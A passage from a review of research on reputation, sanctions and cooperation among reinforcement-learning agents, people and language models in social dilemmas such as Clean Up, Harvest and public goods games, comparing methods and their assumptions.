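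Reputation probably affected how people played. Their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. But the colours and bars also made it easier to see when the river needed another cleaner and to aim the game's fining beam at free-riders. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues accept that something other than reputation could explain the results.

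People needed very little practice. After a short tutorial, their groups' scores did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, whereas each agent trained for 100 million steps. The dilemma people faced was milder than the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, because someone who cleaned a lot while the others did little still collected about 150 apples, more than the average of 110 when nobody cleaned much. Free-riding brought more apples only when others were cleaning, with a free-rider collecting 466 compared with 372 when everyone cleaned.

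### People who pay to punish

By the early 2000s, economists had found that people will give up money to punish free-riders even when they gain nothing material from it. Cooperation in these experiments was high when players could punish one another and broke down when they could not. The motive seems to be anger at free-riders. Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners had no such motive and stopped punishing when it lowered their reward. A pseudo-reward for punishing gives learners an incentive to punish, roughly as anger does for people.

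Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that people punish others besides free-riders. They ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token a player puts into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing a token leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off and the group 0.6 better off. In one version, players can then spend 1 token to take 3 from another player, the same 3-to-1 ratio as in the running example. Players never learn who punished them.

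A player who keeps all 20 tokens is 12 better off than one who contributes them, so four such deductions cancel the gain, but only if contributors don't suffer the same deductions.

Players punished free-riders to a similar degree in every city, but cities differed greatly in how much players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Punishing these contributors was rarest in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones.

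Groups contributed less in cities where cooperators were punished more. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 per cent in the most cooperative. Free-riders also responded less to punishment where cooperators were punished more (a correlation of −0.87 across the cities), and in some cities the option to punish did not raise cooperation at all. Unjust punishment weakens deterrence among reinforcement learners in the same way.

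Revenge partly explains why players punished cooperators. In the pooled data from all the cities, players who received more punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. Players did not know who had punished them and may have guessed that it was the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of cooperators in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation.

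Even well-aimed punishment helps a group only if the norm it enforces is good. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that people also used punishment to uphold inefficient norms in a four-player game where contributing was wasteful. Vinitsky and colleagues' learners ran the same risk when they settled on blue fields that none of them preferred.

### Language models and the threat of punishment

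In such a game, a language model receives a prompt containing the rules and the results so far, and outputs a number. Its weights, the internal values set by training, don't change during the game, so it can respond to earlier rounds only if the prompt describes them.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models from 2024, play Herrmann and colleagues' game. Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that each model plays at a level that depends on the type of game and stays at that level. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly. The largest model contributed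 about 2 to 3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But it almost always contributed its usual amount in the final round, even when the prompt announced that round.

Teo then added the punishment stage and described the same sanction in four ways. The table shows average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens.

| Parameters | No sanctions | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
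|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | – | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | – | – | – |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Teo's main comparison, which matches the "deduction" wording, shows changes of −0.25 to −2.32 tokens. For people, Teo gives a rise of about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. That figure comes from experiments where punishment worked well, and Herrmann and colleagues' results show it doesn't hold everywhere.

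A more serious problem is that the models may not have been told that others could punish them. In Teo's published prompts, the request for a contribution doesn't mention punishment. It lists past contributions and earnings, so fines could appear only as unexplained drops in earnings. If the experiment ran this way, the models had no basis for predicting that a low contribution would lead to a fine, and the comparison with people, who know the rules, is weak evidence of how models respond to the threat of punishment.

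Teo concludes that the name of the sanction doesn't explain the fall in contributions, because harsher words didn't consistently lower them. The name still made a large difference in some cases. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.70 tokens under "punishment" and 5.92 under "points", a gap twice as large as any change in Teo's main comparison. Under "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more than it did without sanctions. Some of this variation may be noise, but it still makes the effect of the sanction itself hard to measure.

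The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest model did the opposite. Models that had just received punishment were no more likely to punish, so the punishment wasn't revenge. Teo suggests that models target the most conspicuous contributor from the first round, but in that round the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more. Teo considers the pattern unsettled. The software recorded any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may be higher.

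### Choosing to live with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), language models were told about the sanctions and chose whether to join a group that allowed them. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens apiece to their group's pot. The game multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. Names changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

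The researchers ran the models between January and March 2025 and compared them with people in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The last four rows are for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
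| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

A further reasoning model, o1-preview, contributed 9.2 tokens on average and chose sanctions about half the time.

Llama matched people's contributions, but it almost never punished. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, while people did the reverse. A reward here moves a token from one member to another, so if everyone rewards everyone equally, nobody ends up better off. Such rewards encourage contributions only if high contributors get more of them. It is therefore unclear whether Llama would have contributed nearly as much without sanctions.

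Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to become free-riders. o1-mini fits this description. Its responses included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in the group without sanctions, which is correct for a single round. But o3-mini contributed more, on average, at higher levels of reasoning effort. The high-effort result comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's, but the trend doesn't suggest that more reasoning always means less cooperation. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so their behaviour could reflect other features of the company's training.

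### Punishment written into the prompt

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, instead told each agent when to cooperate and whom to punish. Eight agents, all running Llama 3 70B from 2024, ate out in groups of four and split the bill equally. Each chose a cheap or an expensive meal, and ordering the expensive one counted as defecting. Their prompts assigned one of four strategies:

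- The **easy-going cooperator** always cooperates and never punishes.
- The **cooperator-punisher** cooperates and punishes defectors.
- The **moralist** also punishes agents that fail to punish.
- The **reluctant cooperator** defects until someone punishes it, then always cooperates.

The moralist's instructions contain a metanorm. After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and adopted the other's strategy with probability

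1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff))

An agent whose payoff is 2 lower than the other's therefore switches about 88 per cent of the time, while one with an equal payoff switches half the time.

When the prompts gave no sizes for the fines, the language model generated its own, and reluctant cooperators took over. When a fine took three or six times as much from the target as from the punisher, moralists and cooperator-punishers took over instead. This agrees with an older mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson, but there were only six simulations, one for each combination of fines and starting strategies, and each lasted ten meals.

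The model followed its instructions without error when ordering meals and almost without error when punishing. But the researchers wrote the strategies, including the metanorm, and a formula decided which ones spread, so the experiment doesn't test whether a language model would give up some of its own payoff to punish others if it could choose not to.

### Prompted models and trained policies

These experiments measure how a model behaves before it has learned from the game's rewards. A language model trained by reinforcement learning in such a game would start from this behaviour rather than from random actions. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners failed because too few of them initially treated agents with good and bad reputations differently for a good reputation to be worth having. A population that starts by contributing 18 of 20 tokens might never have that problem.

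Prompting can't show whether such behaviour would survive training. When a prompted model spends fictional tokens to punish, its weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, the same choice would lower the reward that shapes the model's future behaviour, which is how the second-order free-rider problem arises among learners. But training could equally improve how models punish. The agents in Köster and colleagues' berry world also punished badly at first, and they learned to target offenders because each correct hit earned a reward.

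Behaviour that looks human may also come from memory, because public goods games with punishment are well known and probably appear in a model's training data. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in NormGym by inventing arbitrary norms, and they tested much newer models. However, the small model they trained on such norms never had to choose whether to give up reward to enforce one.

The results may not apply to newer models either. The models in the three studies of punishment date from 2024 and early 2025, and Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied 48-fold across 25 models. Those models defected in the last round of a game with a known end, which the Qwen models almost never did. A model that takes the last round into account may also factor in that punishing then can't benefit it later.

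## What the designers supply and what the agents learn

A language model starts a game with habits from its earlier training, while a learner that starts at random has only what its designers supply and what it discovers through reward. The table compares the main methods by what the designers supply and what the agents learn.

| Method | Cue to others' conduct | Who sees sanctions or reputations | What counts as a violation, and who decides | Why agents punish or give | Set to fit the game | What agents learn |
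|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious agents | Everyone's recent earnings | Everyone sees earnings | Earning more than the punisher; designers | Envy term in the reward | Weight of envy, size of fine | When and whom to fine |
| Fixed labels | Public label, 0 or 1 | Everyone | Stern judging; designers | Refusing a bad partner saves the cost of helping | Share of seeds, weight of introspection | Whom to help |
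| Gossip Agents | Red or yellow colour, or a list of opinions | Agents within the broadcast radius | A rule for each game; designers | Hitting agents in bad standing carries no penalty | Assessment rule | Moves, including when to fire |
| LR2 | Neighbours' reputations | Neighbours | Whatever neighbours learn to score badly | Scoring is free and can make neighbours cooperate | Weights of reputation and agreement | Moves and scores |
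| COOPER | Last two encounters, plus gossip | Neighbours in the gossip network | Each agent learns its own standard | Refusing to help saves the cost | Starting opinion, weight of conformity | Moves, judging, how to weigh gossip |
| Berry taboo | Offender changes colour | Everyone but the offender | Eating a taboo berry; designers | 35 points for a correct hit | Taboos, points | Catching offenders, avoiding berries |
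| Classifier Norm Model | Colour shows an agent's last work | Everyone, through a public record | Whatever the group tends to punish | Pseudo-reward | Pseudo-rewards, colouring, when to freeze the classifier | What the group punishes, whom to hit, what work to do |
| Sanctioning matrix | Current role | Neighbours | Entries in the matrix; a search over lifetimes | Compulsion | Matrix, complexity penalty | Which role to take |
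| Partner choice with punishment | Public score, last moves | Everyone | Defecting; designers | Net reward of 2 | Rewards and reputation points | Partners, moves, whom to punish |
| Fines kept by the punisher | None; agents guess the next move | The two players | Any move the punisher picks | The punisher keeps the fine | Size of fine | Moves, and which move to penalise |
| Adaptive Punishment | Current actions of agents in view | No public display | Actions that harm the punisher; each agent's predictor | Formula | Size of fine | Which actions do harm, and moves |
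| Reputation-motivated agents in Clean Up | Recent cleaning | Everyone, unless anonymous | Cleaning less than average; designers | Agents only penalise themselves, through a pseudo-reward | Two weights | When to clean |
| Gifting beam | None | Nobody sees who gave | Nothing | No lasting motive | Size of gift, budget | To tag rivals and stop giving |
| LIO | Others' current actions | Recipients | Whatever lowers the giver's reward | Calculated effect on what recipients learn | Largest payment, weight of its cost | Payments and moves |
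| LASE | Others' current actions | Recipients | Helping less than expected; formula | Formula | No gift size to set | How much others' actions help, and moves |
| DRIVE | Messages about rewards | Neighbours | Earning more than a neighbour's average; formula | Built-in exchange | No payment size to set | Moves |

### Marks, motives and new assumptions

In many of these worlds, agents can see what others did, so they don't have to remember it. Offenders in the berry world change colour, idle planters turn grey, and Wu and Silva's agents look red to anyone with a bad opinion of them. In Wu and Silva's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent sees its opinions of the others sorted from lowest to highest, so it doesn't know which opinion is about which agent. A learner with such cues can respond to past conduct without recognising individuals. But the designers have to know beforehand which conduct the cue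 should reveal. COOPER agents keep their own opinions without such a mark, and they improved cooperation only moderately in the Coin Game.

Designers also usually supply the motive to punish. They make punishment profitable, add a pseudo-reward for it, or leave the agents no choice. When punishing a defector lowered the punisher's payoff by 3, all of Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations stopped punishing. Lupu and Precup's agents also stopped giving gifts. Agents did learn to punish without an added motive when it benefited them immediately. Perolat and colleagues' agents removed a rival for apples by tagging it, and agents that could choose partners earned 1 instead of 0 by retaliating against a defector.

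Agents need less help to cooperate in milder dilemmas. Ren and colleagues also tested LR2 in snowdrift games, where an agent does better by cooperating if the other defects, and in stag hunts. In both games, agents that could see learned scores but got no reputational reward cooperated 98 to 99 per cent of the time, almost as often as full LR2 agents. In the harder Prisoner's Dilemma, agents of this kind never cooperated.

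Methods that remove one assumption tend to add another. The Classifier Norm Model works without access to others' rewards, but it needs a record of sanctions and colours that track behaviour. COOPER drops LR2's reputational reward but relies on honest gossip. Tang and colleagues' punishers don't profit from punishing, but they can't choose not to punish. DRIVE adjusts payments to the size of the game's rewards, provided that agents report those rewards truthfully.

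### Doing without other agents' rewards

Envious agents have to know what everyone else earns. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tests whether agents can estimate this instead. Each agent trains a neural network to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the network to the other agents' experiences to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In Escape Room, an agent that has earned 10 by leaving estimates the same reward for another agent that leaves.

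The estimates replace true rewards in a standard social preference. An agent with a benevolent preference gains when the others do well on average, while an inequity-averse agent loses when others are ahead of it or it is ahead of them. Benevolence generally worked best when the estimates changed only how strongly each action was reinforced. Inequity aversion worked best when they changed the reward itself, with a "look-ahead" that credits other agents with what they can expect to earn soon. Without the look-ahead, an agent that is cleaning looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it.

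The table shows average returns over eight runs, with five agents in Escape Room and Clean Up and seven in Harvest. The highest possible total in Escape Room is 17, when three agents lose 1 each at the lever and two gain 10 each.

| Preference | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Harvest, total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
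| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

Agents can learn to cooperate without seeing others' rewards. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of those rewards than with the true values, and they shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally. The look-ahead is a more likely explanation for their advantage than the one Mohamed and colleagues suspect, which is that true rewards get in the way. Only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead in this comparison, and it doubled their return. Without it, they would have earned less than the agents with true rewards.

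Harvest went less well. Its fining beam takes 50 from the target, and this large penalty dominates what the reward network learns. Benevolent agents with estimates gathered twice as much as ordinary learners, but their poorest member got 9 apples instead of 28. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored everyone else gathered 302 and left its poorest member with 31. (The negative totals come from agents fining one another and varied enormously between runs.)

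The method also partly failed when agents saw only the 15 by 15 squares around them. Benevolent agents produced about as much in Clean Up as before, but inequity-averse agents with estimates earned nothing. Their estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The failure came from the look-ahead, which had to value views of unfamiliar parts of the map. Agents with true rewards also harvested nothing when the look-ahead was added.

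In place of rewards, each agent receives every other agent's observations and actions during training. Mohamed and colleagues write that an agent could have obtained all of this by watching. That is true when everyone sees the whole map, but an agent with a limited view receives images of places it can't see. The method also assumes that the same events reward everyone. When two of five agents got a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1, groups using estimated rewards still shared more evenly than groups using true rewards. This was a weak test of whether misjudging others' values matters, because the agents that knew the true values didn't act on the difference either.

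The designers also had a lot to tune. They compared 108 settings for five agents in Clean Up, and in five-agent Escape Room only 3 of 16 variants of their method came within 10 per cent of the best total.

### A ledger of who is ahead

In Escape Room, the same agents ended up pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues addressed this with a "standing ledger", in which each agent keeps a running average of every agent's return per episode, using estimates for the others. From this it calculates how far ahead it has been:

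ahead = a / (a + c)

Here a is the average amount by which the agent's own record exceeds each of the others', counting zero for anyone with an equal or better record. c is the size of the agent's own record plus the average size of the others'. The agent then subtracts κ × ahead × reward from any positive reward it gets.

Suppose two agents always leave and earn 10, while three always pull the lever and earn −1. For an agent that leaves, a is (0 + 11 + 11 + 11)/4 = 8.25 and c is 10 + (10 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 13.25, so the agent is ahead by 0.38. With κ = 4, one of the values used, its reward falls from 10 to about −5.3, which gives it a reason to let another agent leave.

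In each of four comparisons, Mohamed and colleagues did eight runs with the ledger and eight without. They counted the lever as shared if every agent had a positive average return and all left about equally often. This happened in 30 of the 32 runs with the ledger and in none of the 32 without it.

Sharing reduced the total to between 71 and 80 per cent of the maximum, because the agents had no way to agree whose turn it was. In one five-agent set-up, each agent pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of 0.35. If the agents chose independently, exactly three would pull it 18 per cent of the time, which matches the observed rate. Giving all the agents the same accurate ledger recovered almost none of the loss.

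The ledger records earnings, much as a reputation records conduct, but no agent uses it to treat another differently. It only reduces its owner's reward, so it works only in agents built with it. The designers also had to delay it until some agent was averaging more than 2 per episode, because a ledger that applied from the start prevented cooperation from forming. In Clean Up, none of the 24 versions they tried clearly helped.

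### Agents with unequal rewards or abilities

Comparing rewards is a good way to judge conduct only if agents that behave the same way earn the same rewards. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three, so an agent that compared their sentences would mistake the betrayer for the victim.

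Demir and colleagues gave five agents in Harvest a reward of 0.5 per apple and five others 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners lost so much reward for earning less than others that they stopped moving, and the high earners took all the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tried social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average reward and its own departs from a target. Low and high earners then fired the time-out beam equally often, but high earners spent more time in time-out. This suggests that low earners were aiming at high earners, since removing one narrows the gap.

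Their remedy has three parts. First, they rescale each agent's recent reward to its position between the lowest and highest values it has had so far, which puts agents with different rewards on the same scale. Second, they give agents with more influence a larger weight on their social preference. Third, agents get their information from others in view, who also pass on what they last heard about agents out of view. With these changes, low earners no longer singled out high earners in Harvest, and agents in an unequal Coin Game learned faster to leave each other's coins alone. When half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam, the two types also behaved more alike.

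The remedy still assumes that agents reveal how well they are doing and pass on reports honestly. An agent's range also covers only what it has experienced, so an agent that has hardly eaten reaches the top of its range with its best spell so far, even if it could do much better. The designers set the weights by hand, so they have to know which agents have the advantage, although Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the weights in future.

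Most of the methods in the comparison table have been tried only on agents with identical rewards and abilities. For instance, a rule that penalises agents for cleaning less than average would also penalise an agent that is just slower at cleaning.

### What a common benchmark covers

A shared set of worlds makes it easier to see whether a method works beyond the game its designers chose. SocialJax offers nine, including Clean Up, the Coin Game and three versions of Harvest. Guo and colleagues used it to run a billion training steps of the Coin Game in under 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in the older Melting Pot benchmark, depending on the training software.

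SocialJax includes no method that learns reputations or sanctions. Its algorithms are ordinary learners with individual or shared rewards, two methods that use centralised training, social value orientation, and a reward exchange in which agents pass on a fixed share of their rewards. In two versions of Harvest, agents can defend a room of apples by zapping intruders, which is the closest the benchmark comes to sanctioning. Adding the Classifier Norm Model would require changing the benchmark so that agents' colours show their past work.

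Its results still show how much the best constant varies between games. Guo and colleagues varied the weight an agent gives to every other agent's reward relative to its own, from 0 (fully selfish) to 1 (a common reward). The table gives the smallest weight they tried that reached at least 95 per cent of the best return, and what a weight of 0.5 would achieve in every game.

| World | Smallest sufficient weight | Return at 0.5, as a share of the best |
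|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining (gold needs several miners) | 0.25 | 100% |
| Coin Game | 0.5 | 99% |
| Clean Up | 0.5 | 100% |
| Mushrooms (some feed only the others) | 0.5 | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 0.5 | 100% |
| Harvest, one entrance per room | 0.75 | 92% |
| Harvest, two entrances per room | 0.75 | 85% |
| Harvest, open map | 1 | 67% |
| Gift Refinement (gifts triple in value) | 1 | 59% |

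One setting would therefore do well in five worlds out of nine. Payoffs alone don't always predict the right value. In the Coin Game, a player who takes the other's coin gains 1 and the other loses 2, so a weight of 0.5 is exactly break-even. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes three when an agent gives it away, so any weight above one-third should make giving worthwhile. Yet agents did far better with a common reward, perhaps because they found it hard to learn the benefit of giving.

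Results with social value orientation varied even more across games. Agents given a target of equal rewards earned 160 of a possible 162 in the Coin Game, but only 51 of 1,411 in Clean Up.

### For and against custom worlds

Researchers can see what one mechanism does by designing an environment around it. Wu and Silva fixed how agents judge one another and combine opinions to isolate the effect of how far gossip travels, even though agents can learn to judge, as those in LR2 and COOPER do. Köster and colleagues wrote the taboos themselves so that they could add a second one without changing anything else. Anastassacos and colleagues kept the kind of game and labels that evolutionary models use but had agents learn from their own rewards, which let them conclude that those models tend to overestimate how much cooperation reputation brings. Features that the designers supplied to both sides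 of such a comparison can't by themselves explain the difference between the results.

The same choices make it hard to tell whether a method will work elsewhere. Tang and colleagues set the fine separately for each game, and Wu and Silva wrote a new assessment rule for Harvest. Wu and Silva kept the weight of reputation at 1 in both games, but this gave it far more influence in Harvest, where the game's own rewards per step are much smaller. They write that agents learned cooperative strategies that nobody had explicitly prescribed, but the Harvest rule prescribes much of what those strategies involve.

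Ren and colleagues object that hand-written norms require extensive knowledge of the environment, which is hard to get in complex worlds. LR2 agents learn the norm instead, but the designers still have to choose how strongly reputation affects reward, and cooperation depends heavily on that choice.

Methods often did poorly when other researchers tried them in new games. LIO did badly in Kong and colleagues' worlds, Schmid and colleagues' fines in three of Tang and colleagues' games, and LR2 in the harder dilemmas of *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*. These failures are some evidence that the methods depend on their original settings, but the methods may also have been tuned less carefully, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's.

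How much it matters that designers supply some of the social behavior depends on what a method is for. Köster and colleagues' berry world, Yaman and colleagues' settlement and McKee and colleagues' Clean Up study are mainly social science. People already have institutions and feelings about free-riders, so a model of human groups can reasonably start with a taboo or a concern for reputation, as long as it doesn't claim to explain where they come from. The better test of such a model is whether its agents behave like people, which McKee and colleagues checked directly. Vinitsky and colleagues want to model human norms, but they also suggest that cars could learn driving customs from public sanctions.

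LR2, Gossip Agents, LIO, DRIVE and Adaptive Punishment are closer to engineering. Ren and colleagues and Wu and Silva both give self-driving cars as an example of agents that need to cooperate. For such uses, the parts that designers supply have to exist outside the simulation, and the agents' owners have to leave them in place. A company whose cars would do better without a reputational reward could remove it. Cooperation among LR2 agents more than halved when only a tenth of them gave little weight to reputation.
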